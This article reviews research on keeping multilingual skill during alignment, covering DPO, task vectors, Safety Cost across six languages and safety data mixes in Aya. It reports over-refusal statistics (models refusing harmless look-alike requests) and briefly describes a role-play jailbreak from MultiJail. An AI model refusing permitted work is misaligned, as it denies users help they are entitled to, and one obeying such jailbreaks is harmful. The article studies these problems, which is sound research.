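# Preserving multilingual skill during alignment through data balancing and model merging

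## What alignment changes in a multilingual model, and how it is measured

A multilingual language model is one neural network that reads and writes many languages with a single set of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, mostly web pages, and picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason in the languages that are well represented in the corpus. A pretrained model makes a poor assistant because it only continues text, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions. The second stage, called alignment or post-training, makes the model follow instructions, match human preferences and refuse harmful requests.

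Because most alignment data is in English, a model may lose some of its skill in other languages during alignment, and it may refuse a dangerous request in English yet answer the same request in Somali. Researchers have tried two broad remedies. Data balancing means choosing how much of each language and each kind of example goes into the training set. Model merging means training several copies of a model on different data, then combining their weights into one model without further training.

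### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Alignment usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts paired with good answers. Training adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. If π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer y to prompt x, then for a good answer y₊ SFT minimizes the loss −log π_θ(y₊|x), which falls towards zero as the probability of y₊ approaches 1.

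Preference training follows. Each example holds a prompt and two answers, one of which a person or another model preferred. The older method fits a separate reward model to these comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model. Their method, known as DPO, trains the language model on the pairs directly, with this loss for each pair:

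$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_+) - g(y_-)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

Here y₊ is the preferred answer, y₋ the rejected one, and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the SFT model. The gain g(y) measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable an answer has become since then. The logistic function σ turns the difference between the two answers' gains into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss falls as the preferred answer's gain rises relative to the rejected one's. The constant β sets how closely the model stays to its frozen copy, because with a larger β a smaller shift in probabilities is enough to lower the loss. Pairs in which the rejected answer has gained more than the preferred one get the most weight in each update, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a model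 can degenerate without this weighting.

Neither loss contains a term for language. Both are averages over the training examples, and DPO uses the frozen copy only to score the answers in those examples. If none of the examples are in Latvian, neither loss measures changes in the model's Latvian.

Alignment data is mostly English. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the dataset for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, was over 96% English. *Pragyaan* (2025), a project on post-training data for Indian languages, found that newer instruction and preference datasets are still mostly English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a count by Röttger and colleagues in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were English only.

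Pretraining data also leans toward English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimated its language mix by having each model generate 100,000 sequences and counting how many were in each language. English made up a much larger share of the output than it does of Common Crawl, the public web archive. Part of the imbalance comes from a shortage of data in other languages, and new data helps. *Multi-SFT* (2026) assembled 502,818 prompt-answer pairs in five European languages. Models tuned on them did better outside English than models tuned on the English originals, and largely kept their English scores.

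### Lost skill, weaker refusal and over-refusal

A model has lost skill in a language if it handles that language worse after alignment than before. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) measured this loss in 101 languages by comparing pretrained models with their post-trained versions. Each test item is a pair of sentences that differ in one inflection, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". The model scores a point if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50% on average. Average accuracy fell from 81.9% to 78.3% across the largest models of six families.

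After post-training, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 62.5% in the languages with the least web text and from 97.9% to 94.5% in those with the most. The low-resource languages lost slightly less in raw points, but the models had started only about 15 points above chance in them and lost nearly a fifth of that margin, against about 7% in the high-resource languages. Chen and Jumelet therefore conclude that low-resource languages lose most. Adjusting for chance looks fair, and a separate check supports the conclusion. Among items that the pretrained model got right by an equal margin, the odds of getting the item wrong after post-training were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the lowest-resource group than in the highest. However, the test covers only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles, and the loss cannot be traced to a particular training step because the developers have not published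 their post-training recipes. The loss ranged from 1.4% of above-chance accuracy in the TinyAya family to 30.9% in Gemma 4.

Weaker refusal is a different failure, in which the model may understand the language tolerably well but still answers requests it would refuse in English. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused all 100 harmful prompts in English but only 7 of them in Somali. Of the four models tested, Gemma-2-9B refused the most Somali prompts, at 60. A missing refusal isn't always a harmful answer. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) notes that models also follow instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources, so some of the Somali prompts may have drawn only muddled answers.

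Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, because it resembles a harmful one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured it with harmless near-copies of harmful prompts. An instruction-tuned Olmo model refused 10.3% of them in English, 47.9% in Czech and 6.5% in Amharic. A Llama model refused 6.4% in English and 25.0% in Amharic, so a language with little over-refusal in one model can have much more in another. After safety training in many languages, the Llama model's over-refusal rate in Amharic fell to zero.

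Weaker refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal of harmless ones do not always occur together. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) tested five leading models of that year on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of the 24 official EU languages. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2, accepted more harmful prompts in languages with less web text, but none of the five rejected more harmless prompts in those languages.

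Fixing one problem can worsen another. For example, suppose a model is safe in English but less safe in Swahili, and its developers add Swahili safety data. They then test it in Swahili on 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and 100 reading questions.

| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless look-alikes refused | Reading questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
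| Before | 40 | 3 | 70 |
| After training on refusals only | 95 | 35 | 61 |
| After training on refusals mixed with ordinary requests | 85 | 8 | 72 |

In the refusals-only data, every Swahili prompt ends in a refusal, so the model learns to refuse even harmless requests, such as a farmer asking how to kill weeds. It also gets no practice at reading Swahili. Adding ordinary Swahili requests fixes both problems, but the model loses some refusals that the developers wanted. If the developers had trained only on ordinary Swahili, a model that used to answer a bomb question with nonsense might answer it competently, and its unsafe rate would rise because its Swahili had improved.

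### Forgetting

When a multilingual model loses skill in a language during alignment, the cause is often forgetting. The model uses largely the same weights for English, Hindi and Swahili, and each training step adjusts them to lower the loss on the current batch. If the batch is all English, nothing in it prevents a change that improves English but harms Hindi. During pretraining, Hindi text appeared regularly and corrected such changes, but an English alignment set contains no Hindi to do this.

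Because languages share parts of the network, a gain in one language can also spread to others. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) describes both this spread and forgetting, and finds that the risk of forgetting is greatest when a small model is trained on a large amount of new data. Languages do not share every part of the network equally. Studies reviewed in *Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) suggest that language-specific processing happens mostly in the early and middle layers, while the model's intermediate representations are biased towards English.

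*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reports results from reinforcement learning on a model for English and eight Indian languages. The training rewarded mathematics, structured output, tool use and multiple-choice questions, but not answering in the user's language. On XQuAD, where the model must extract an answer from a supplied passage, the score rose by 11.7 points in English and fell by 19.3 in the Indian languages under the same scoring rule, but multiple-choice scores in the Indian languages rose. The loss was in a skill that the training tasks did not resemble, in languages that the rewards did not protect, and an average over all tests would have hidden it.

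Alignment can also shift a model away from English. When the same team trained on Indian-language data alone, with a reward for Indian-language answers, the model began to answer English prompts in Indian scripts. They kept 9.9% English data in the final mixture to prevent this. Refusals can weaken too. Lemofouet and colleagues report a study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning an aligned model on harmless data in a new language made it less safe.

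### The task vector

Any stage of training moves the weights from one point to another, and one can record that movement and reuse it. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named it the task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

The subtraction is done weight by weight. Researchers apply the vector by multiplying it by a scaling factor λ, chosen on held-out data, and adding the result to any model of the same architecture. Adding it to the original model with λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, a λ between 0 and 1 goes part of the way, and a negative λ moves the model away from the fine-tuned behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell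 from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little change in how well the model predicted ordinary text.

Vectors can also be added together. Adding two from different image-classification tasks produced one model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the two specialist models. Adding the vectors for all eight tasks gave 91.2%, so some interference builds up. Most of the vectors were close to orthogonal, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions, except where tasks resembled each other.

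Merging is attractive for alignment because developers can train a language expert on Hindi data alone and a safety expert on refusals alone, then add both sets of weight changes to the original model. Results from image classifiers can't show whether speaking Hindi and refusing harmful requests are as separable as telling cars from handwritten digits. The merging algorithms developed since then differ largely in how they handle overlap between the changes.

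### The tests, and what a model judge can get wrong

A handful of tests recur in this research.

| Test | Contents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | Harmful prompts in English and in translation | Unsafe rate |
| Aya Red-teaming | 7,419 harmful prompts by native speakers of eight languages | Unsafe rate |
| Dolly-200 | 200 open-ended everyday prompts, in translation | Win rate |
| MMMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions, in translation | Accuracy |
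| Belebele | Multiple-choice reading questions on short passages | Accuracy |
| MGSM | School mathematics word problems, in translation | Accuracy |
| FLORES | Sentences to translate | Overlap with a reference translation |
| XSTest | 250 hand-written safe prompts that look unsafe | Share refused |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic, in ten categories | Share refused |

The unsafe rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers harmfully. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. The Aya Red-teaming set, which Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) built for *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, separates harms that people recognise anywhere from local harms that require cultural knowledge to recognise. About a third of its prompts are local, such as a Filipino prompt against schooling for the Badjao, an indigenous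 group.

Translation can change what a test measures. Kanepajs and colleagues inspected 19 "harmful" Latvian prompts that models had accepted and found that 2 had become harmless when translated from English. Answer format can also distort scores. Raj and colleagues saw a mathematics score rise by about 35 points, but 95% of that gain was associated with the model putting its final answer in the expected box more often (92% of the time, up from 55%), and accuracy among boxed answers barely changed.

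Unsafe rates and over-refusal also need different measurement tools. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier such as Llama Guard labels a needless refusal "safe", so it can't detect over-refusal. The usual alternative is to search answers for stock refusal phrases, which requires a list of phrases for each language. The original OR-Bench detector covered only English. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) compiled French and German lists from model responses.

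Win rates and many unsafe rates come from a language model acting as judge, because native-speaking annotators are slow and expensive. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that relied on such judges. Of these, 23 checked the judge against people or reference labels in at least one language, though sometimes that language was English, where the judge's reliability is least in doubt. Eight ran no check. The survey cites Fu and Liu, who found an average agreement of about 0.3 across 25 languages, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Using larger judges did not directly solve the problem. It also cites Hada and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 gave higher scores where human raters disagreed, especially in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. Inflated scores there would hide lost skill in the languages most at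 risk of losing it. Judges also tend to favour long answers and their own output.

Judges seem more reliable in better-resourced languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026), which relies on a judge to measure "Safety Cost", found that GPT-5-mini agreed with native speakers about as well in Korean (0.63) and Chinese (0.65) as in English (0.66), though the study had one annotator per language.

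For harm, the most informative check comes from Aakanksha and colleagues, who had native speakers and GPT-4 rate the same answers in six languages. GPT-4 rated 30.8% of the untuned model's answers harmful, while the native speakers rated 56.7% harmful. After SFT, the figures were 11.2% and 25.6%. Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement as high, and the two sets of ratings did match on 67% to 82% of individual answers. They also ranked all four models in the same order, so GPT-4 gave the same comparison of methods as the native speakers. But its ratings put the untuned model's harm rate at about half the level the speakers found, and they show SFT removing 64% of the harm, compared with 55% by the speakers' ratings.

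## Measuring the cost of safety training in six languages

A safety-trained model that answers poorly in Thai may have lost ability during safety training, or it may never have been good at Thai. Testing that model alone can't show which is true. Yoon and colleagues therefore compared each model with a copy that had its refusal behaviour removed without further training and kept most of its other abilities. A weakness in Thai that dates from pretraining should affect both equally.

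### Safety Cost and Marginal Safety Cost

Both copies answer the same harmless prompt, and a judge picks the more helpful answer. The Safety Cost in a language L is the probability that the judge prefers the counterpart. The Marginal Safety Cost (MSC) is the difference from English:

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(M_{\text{unaligned}} \succ M_{\text{aligned}} \mid L), \qquad \text{MSC}_L = \text{Cost}_L - \text{Cost}_{\text{English}}$$

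Suppose that on 100 English prompts the judge prefers the counterpart 20 times and the safety-trained model 60 times, and calls 20 ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the English Safety Cost is 30%. If the counterpart wins 35 times on 100 Korean prompts, with 20 ties, the Korean Safety Cost is 45%. The Marginal Safety Cost for Korean is the difference, +15 points.

The name "Safety Cost" can mislead. A value of 50% means that safety training made no difference on balance, since two identical models would split the wins evenly. In the example, the judge preferred the safety-trained model in both languages, but by a smaller margin in Korean. A positive Marginal Safety Cost therefore means that safety training had a less favorable result in Korean than in English, not necessarily that it made the Korean answers worse.

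### The models, prompts and judge

The four models were Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, and Gemma-3-27B from Google. Yoon and colleagues avoided small models because they follow instructions less well outside English, which would make helpfulness harder to compare.

The prompts had to be harmless but look sensitive, because ordinary requests rarely trigger a model's safety behaviour. The team drew 100 each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the part of OR-Bench closest to the line between harmless and harmful. They machine-translated these 300 prompts into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, which gave 1,800 prompts across the six languages. Native speakers rated 50 Korean and 50 Chinese translations on how well they preserved the meaning, and gave both sets about 4.8 out of 5.

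GPT-5-mini judged every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, on a five-step scale from "significantly better" for one answer to "significantly better" for the other. The team instructed it to judge only usefulness and not to reward refusals or moralising. To measure protection, the team ran both copies on MultiJail's harmful prompts and had GPT-4.1 label the answers. The Safety Gain is the drop in the unsafe rate from the counterpart to the safety-trained model.

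### Who pays more, and for how much protection

The table gives each model's English Safety Cost, averaged over the three prompt sets, and then the Marginal Safety Cost of the other languages in percentage points.

| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (Safety Cost, %) | 50.1 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | −6.0 | +5.6 | +16.1 | −1.8 |
| Vietnamese | +1.8 | +11.6 | +20.1 | −10.4 |
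| Arabic | +4.6 | +12.9 | +19.3 | −13.3 |
| Korean | +3.8 | +12.2 | +20.1 | −13.6 |
| Thai | −1.2 | +12.5 | +21.1 | −12.4 |
| Mean of the five | +0.6 | +10.9 | +19.3 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that non-English users consistently bear a higher Safety Cost holds for only two of the four model families. Gemma and Qwen2.5 clearly show a higher cost in every non-English language tested. For Llama the average gap is close to zero, and with 300 prompts per language the standard error of a gap is roughly four points, so most of the Llama gaps could be noise. The pattern reverses for Qwen3 in runs with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A second set of Qwen3 figures, apparently with reasoning on, has smaller gaps, with Chinese about six points above English and Korean about six below.

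The unsafe rates show what users got in exchange. Each cell gives the counterpart's rate and then the safety-trained model's, in percent.

| | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.5 → 7.9 | 66.0 → 6.7 | 83.8 → 5.4 | 78.7 → 6.7 |
| Chinese | 34.3 → 12.7 | 64.4 → 4.4 | 85.4 → 7.9 | 75.9 → 3.5 |
| Vietnamese | 34.9 → 16.2 | 67.3 → 9.2 | 85.1 → 8.3 | 77.5 → 7.9 |
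| Arabic | 33.7 → 15.2 | 63.2 → 3.2 | 84.4 → 8.3 | 77.1 → 7.0 |
| Korean | 29.5 → 12.7 | 67.3 → 6.0 | 82.2 → 5.7 | 75.2 → 10.2 |
| Thai | 34.0 → 8.9 | 60.0 → 3.2 | 82.5 → 3.5 | 77.1 → 6.7 |

Llama's counterpart gives harmful answers to only about a third of the harmful prompts, so it seems to have kept much of the original's caution. If so, the Llama comparison may understate how much safety training reduces skill in every language, because it compares a cautious model with a slightly less cautious one.

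Yoon and colleagues place most non-English languages in what they call a double-penalty zone, with a smaller Safety Gain and a higher Safety Cost than English. By the figures above, 9 of the 20 combinations of model and language fall in this zone, and in most of those one of the two penalties is slight. Llama's unsafe rate is 13% to 16% in Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean, against 8% in English, but its Safety Cost in those languages is less than five points higher than in English. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean, Gemma's Safety Cost is 16 to 20 points higher than in English, but its Safety Gain is at most 2.2 points lower, or about seven prompts.

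Safety Gain is also an awkward measure of protection because it depends on how harmful the counterpart was. Qwen2.5 counts as under-protected in Thai because its gain is 56.8 points, against 59.4 in English, even though the safety-trained model's unsafe rate in Thai is 3.2%, half the English rate. A Thai speaker is therefore better protected than an English speaker but gets less helpful answers, which is a trade-off rather than a double penalty.

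For Qwen3, safety training appears to reduce helpfulness less in the other languages than in English. The team attributes this to the safety behaviour failing to activate outside English. A model that rarely refuses loses little helpfulness, but it exposes its users to more harm. The Korean results fit this explanation. The unsafe rate is 10.2% in Korean and 6.7% in English, and in the runs with reasoning on, the model refused 9% of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts in Korean and 17% in English. The Thai results fit poorly, because the unsafe rate is the same as in English while the refusal rate on those harmless prompts is lower (10%). That looks more like good calibration than a failure to activate.

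In the remaining pattern, a language loses more skill than English for about the same gain in safety. Chinese is the main example. Its Safety Gain is within a point of English in all four models, yet it loses 16 points more than English in Gemma and 6 more in Qwen2.5. In Llama and Qwen3 it loses less than English. A language with plentiful training text, such as Chinese, can therefore still lose more skill than English.

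Yoon and colleagues add that the gap widens as a language's resources shrink. Their summary figure averages the absolute gaps, so it treats a language with a lower Marginal Safety Cost than English the same as one with a higher cost. The signed gaps support the claim for Gemma, where extra tests in French and Ukrainian put the Marginal Safety Cost at about +15 and +27.

The French result also casts doubt on the paper's explanation of the Llama results. The paper suggests that Thai does comparatively well on Llama because it is the only non-English language in the main group that Llama officially supports, so targeted alignment lowered its Safety Cost. But Meta's model card for *llama-3.3-70b-instruct* also lists French as supported, and French has the highest Safety Cost of any language tested on Llama, at about 60%.

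### Refusals and thinner answers

A model can be less useful because it refuses or because its answers are less informative. To see how much of the loss from safety training came from refusals, Yoon and colleagues counted refusals by both copies of the model and compared the counts with the losses.

On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals explain most of the gap. The safety-trained Gemma refused 22% of these prompts in English, 37% in Chinese, 46% in Arabic and 53% in Vietnamese, while its counterpart refused none in any language. Gemma's Safety Cost rose in the same order, from 24% in English to 54% in Vietnamese.

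On the two easier sets, the refusal rates are too similar to account for the Safety Costs. Qwen2.5 refused 9% of the XSTest prompts in both English and Korean, but its Safety Cost was 34.5% in English and 52.0% in Korean. Gemma refused slightly fewer XSTest prompts in Korean (11%) than in English (15%), but its Safety Cost was 17 points higher in Korean. On these sets, the judge must have preferred the answers the counterpart gave.

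To find out why, the team had GPT-4.1 assign one to three labels to each of the judge's written explanations for cases where both copies answered. The most common reasons were that the preferred answer gave more usable detail or covered more of the topic, followed by accuracy and clear structure. The mix of reasons varied little between languages.

One example in the paper is a request for the steps to test security cameras. The safety-trained Qwen2.5 gave ten steps and its counterpart gave fourteen, adding checks on camera movement, alarm integration and record-keeping. The judge called the longer list slightly better, but safety training doesn't seem to have held anything back here. The judge was also instructed to look for missing information, which partly explains the weight it gave to coverage.

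Answer length also affects the gap. In English, Gemma's counterpart wrote answers about 0.7 times as long as the safety-trained model's, while in the other languages the lengths were similar. This probably helps explain why Gemma's gap is so small in English. When the team kept only pairs of similar length, about two thirds of the total, the average gap fell from +19.3 to +13.3 points for Gemma and from +10.9 to +8.0 for Qwen2.5.

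*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for English and African languages, also suggests that refusal counts miss much of the difference between languages. Models often refused close to half of its harmless prompts. Refusal rates did not divide clearly between English and the African languages, but off-target or incoherent answers were more common in the African languages. Without versions of the same models that lack safety training for comparison, it is unclear whether safety training or weak command of the language was responsible.

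### Checking the counterparts

Removing refusal behaviour might damage a model's Korean more or less than its English, which would distort the Marginal Safety Cost. To check, Yoon and colleagues ran both copies on P-MMEval, a multilingual test suite for ordinary skills, and compared the points the counterpart lost in each language with those it lost in English. The average difference was between 0.6 and 1.9 points, depending on the model.

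Gemma's counterpart lost 2.5 points in English and 4.2 in Korean, which should make it less competitive in Korean and so lower the measured cost there. The finding holds for Gemma despite this bias against it. Qwen2.5's counterpart lost 2.5 points in English but only 0.3 in Thai and 0.4 in Arabic, so some of the extra cost in those languages could come from the counterpart's larger loss in English.

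A second control used 300 ordinary instructions that did not look sensitive. If the gaps came from safety behaviour, they should shrink on these prompts, and they did. The average gap fell from +19.3 to +6.2 for Gemma and from +10.9 to −0.1 for Qwen2.5. The Chinese gap on Qwen2.5 did not shrink. It was +5.6 on sensitive-looking prompts and +7.1 on ordinary ones, so safety behaviour does not seem to cause it. Gemma is therefore the only clear case in which safety training hurts performance more in Chinese while giving equal protection.

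The team also trained its own matched pair of models from the pretrained Qwen3-8B-Base instead of using counterparts. Both checkpoints were trained on the same 60,000 multilingual instructions, balanced across the six languages. One was then trained on another 20,000 general instructions in the same mix of languages, and the other on 20,000 English safety examples.

In the matched pair, the Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and between 39.5% and 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Korean was excluded because the small checkpoints wrote broken Korean. The released Qwen3-32B, measured against its counterpart, also had its highest Safety Cost in English. Chinese was 16.4 points below English in the matched pair but only 1.8 points below in the released model. Yoon and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to heavy Chinese alignment at Alibaba, which is plausible, but the company has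 not published its recipe.

This agreement is reassuring about the method, but it comes from the one model family in which safety training hurts English the most. It can't confirm the gaps in Gemma and Qwen2.5, on which the main finding depends, as the team acknowledge. The two checkpoints also differ in more than safety training. The safety examples were all in English and replaced instructions in six languages, so the safety-trained checkpoint had less training outside English. That should have made its losses in those languages larger, yet the judge preferred its answers there more often than not.

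### Checking the judge

The judge agreed with native speakers about as well in Korean and Chinese as in English, and most disagreements were over whether a difference was big enough to matter. The judge and the annotator picked opposite winners in only 20 of 292 cases, and when both named a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time.

Relying on one judge is a common weakness in this field. Only one of the 33 papers surveyed in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* combined several. When Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge a sample again, the languages stayed in the same order but the gaps were somewhat smaller. Averaged over three models, Korean's gap from English fell from 12.7 points to 10.5. They also translated answers in Chinese, Korean and Thai into English and had GPT-5-mini judge them again, which changed the average cost by less than one point.

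Such checks are worth running in every language because a judge's verdicts can change with the language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) gave five models the same correct answers in parallel translations, so a consistent judge would reach the same verdict in each language. Agreement with the English verdicts was better in European languages such as Spanish and German than in Arabic and Telugu, where it was poor. Those judges were older than GPT-5-mini and scored one answer at a time, which may be harder than choosing between two. Still, none of the three checks on GPT-5-mini covered Arabic or Vietnamese, so the 12- to 20-point gaps for Qwen2.5 and Gemma in those languages depend entirely on GPT-5-mini's unverified judgments.

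## How much safety data to mix in: Aya 101 and the Aya Red-teaming experiments

Yoon and colleagues worked with finished models, whose developers seldom publish how much safety data they used. In earlier experiments, from 2023 and 2024, researchers varied the share of safety examples in the training mix themselves and measured both the rate of unsafe responses and general skill.

### Self-Defence

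Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built the MultiJail test from 315 harmful English prompts, which native speakers translated into nine other languages. The mid-2023 version of ChatGPT answered 0.6% of the English prompts unsafely, against an average of 10.2% in the other languages and 28.3% in Bengali. They also ran each prompt behind a jailbreak, an instruction meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. The jailbreak, written in English, told the model to play an amoral chatbot, and it raised the average unsafe rate outside English to 80.9%.

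Their remedy, Self-Defence, uses the model to write its own training data. The researchers give it a few English examples of harmful requests paired with explanations of why they are inappropriate, and of ordinary requests paired with useful answers. The model writes more of both kinds and translates them into each target language, and the researchers then fine-tune it on all the pairs. For ChatGPT, they used 50 English pairs, 30% unsafe and 70% general. Translating these into nine other languages brought the total to 500. After three passes over this set, the average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0% on plain prompts and from 80.9% to 60.0% with the jailbreak.

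They then changed the share of unsafe examples and tested each model on 30 MultiJail prompts per language. They measured general skill with XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and X-CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions. Each test had 180 questions. All figures are percentages.

| Share of safety data | Safe answers, plain prompts | Safe answers, with jailbreak | XNLI accuracy | X-CSQA accuracy | Mean accuracy |
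|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.3 | 37.0 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |
| 30% | 93.0 | 34.0 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 41.4 |
| 70% | 95.3 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 50.0 | 40.8 |
| 100% | 97.7 | 83.7 | 23.3 | 47.2 | 35.3 |

Deng and colleagues read the table as showing that more safety data led to more safe answers but less general capability. They suspect capability fell because most of the refusals in the safety data gave only a brief reason, and they suggest training on fuller explanations instead.

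About three quarters of the lost accuracy came from XNLI, where the all-safety model scored 23%. Guessing among the three options would give 33%, so the model was probably doing something else, such as refusing questions or lecturing about them. X-CSQA shows no steady trend, and with 180 questions a score can move four points by chance. The all-safety model did lose accuracy, but we can't tell from the table whether 30% safety data lowers accuracy more than 10% does.

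The jailbreak results also cast doubt on the headline result. Untuned ChatGPT gave safe answers to under a fifth of the jailbroken prompts. Training on ordinary pairs with no safety data raised that to 37%, and the 3:7 mix did no better, at 34%. So the fall from 80.9% to 60.0% probably had little to do with the safety examples in the mix, though they clearly helped on plain prompts.

### Aya 101 and the dose each language needs

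Every language in Self-Defence got the same 50 pairs. Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) found in *Aya Model* that the same amount of safety data does not protect all languages equally. Their model, Aya 101, came from Cohere For AI, Cohere's research lab. It has 13 billion parameters and follows instructions in 101 languages, about half of them low-resource.

The team used a method they call safety context distillation. It relies on a safety preamble, a text placed before the user's request that tells the model to check for harmful intent and decline if it finds any. An early version of Aya with this preamble refused 88% of harmful test prompts. But a permanent preamble is known to make models refuse harmless requests too, so the team used it only to produce training data. They gathered 1,360 harmful prompts per language, using machine translation where no version existed, and had the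 early model answer each one with the preamble. They then trained on the prompts and refusals with the preamble removed, so that the model would learn to refuse without it.

The team controlled the amount of safety data with a sampling weight, the probability that a given training example comes from the safety set, and tried weights of 0.5% and 3%. Without this weighting, the safety set would have made up less than 0.1% of the 203 million training examples, so even the lower weight repeats it several times. GPT-4 then judged answers to 120 held-out harmful prompts per language. The table gives the percentage of answers judged unsafe for seven of the eleven languages tested.

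| | No safety data | Early model with preamble | Weight 0.5% | Weight 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Chinese | 76 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Hindi | 82 | 23 | 10 | 13 |
| Thai | 88 | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Bengali | 88 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Zulu | 65 | 14 | 26 | 3 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 71 | 28 | 31 | 10 |
| Mean of all eleven | 82 | 12 | 11 | 5 |

With 0.5% safety data, the model was nearly as safe in English as it would get, but it still answered about a quarter of the Zulu prompts and almost a third of the Gaelic ones harmfully. Making it safer in those two languages took the larger share of safety data. Hindi got slightly worse with more safety data, though the difference was about four prompts. Before any safety training, Zulu and Gaelic had the lowest rates of unsafe responses, which Üstün and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker grasp of those languages.

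Part of the Gaelic problem may lie in the training data. The early model wrote the Gaelic "refusals", but even with the preamble it answered 28% of the Gaelic test prompts harmfully. The team removed training answers that were too short, too long or repetitive, about 3% in all, but this filter did not check for harmful ones. Many of the Gaelic examples may therefore have taught the final model to comply with harmful requests. The final model still did much better in Gaelic than the early model, which suggests that refusals learned in other languages carried over.

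Safety training modestly lowered scores on all eight general benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.2 points. Translation out of English dropped from 19.0 to 17.6 on FLORES, and accuracy at picking the right ending for a short story dropped from 90.0% to 86.8%. The model also got worse at recognising toxic text. When people compared the two models on 200 everyday prompts, they preferred the one without safety training 36% of the time and the safety-trained one 28%, with the rest tied. Üstün and colleagues looked for false refusals among the English and Turkish answers and found one arguable case, so they attribute the decline to the sameness of the synthetic refusals instead.

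The paper reports these losses in general skill only for the 3% model, so developers can't tell how much was lost in going from 0.5% to 3%, which is the figure they would want. Since one weight applied to every language, the model may have lost skill in English for protection that only Zulu and Gaelic speakers needed. A separate weight for each language would avoid this.

### How the Aya Red-teaming mixes were built

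Later the same year, Aakanksha and colleagues at Cohere For AI tested how much safety data to mix in, on a smaller scale and with better data. The native speakers who wrote the Aya Red-teaming prompts worked from a list of nine categories of harm, such as hate speech and self-harm, and labelled each prompt global or local. The instructions gave a bomb recipe as a global example. The local example was the phrase "little monkey" for a baby, which is affectionate in some languages and very offensive in Persian. The team trained on six of the eight languages, English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic, because their starting model, an older checkpoint of Aya 23 8B with no particular safety training, covered only those.

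The safety set began with 100 prompts per language, half global and half local. Command R+, a larger Cohere model, rephrased them into many variants. Command R+ and the 35-billion-parameter version of Aya 23 each answered every variant, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This produced 5,457 preference pairs.

The general set started with 10,000 English prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The team machine-translated the prompts and the preferred answers. To avoid training only on translated text, they had Command R+ write a new answer in each language instead of translating the rejected answers, then asked GPT-4 to choose between the new answer and the translated one. GPT-4 preferred the new answer 64% to 80% of the time in Arabic, French, Spanish and Russian, but only 43% of the time in Hindi.

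From these two sets they built three mixes:

| Mix | Safety pairs | General pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% safety | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 15% safety | 5,457 | 30,000 | 35,457 |
| 100% safety | 5,457 | 0 | 5,457 |

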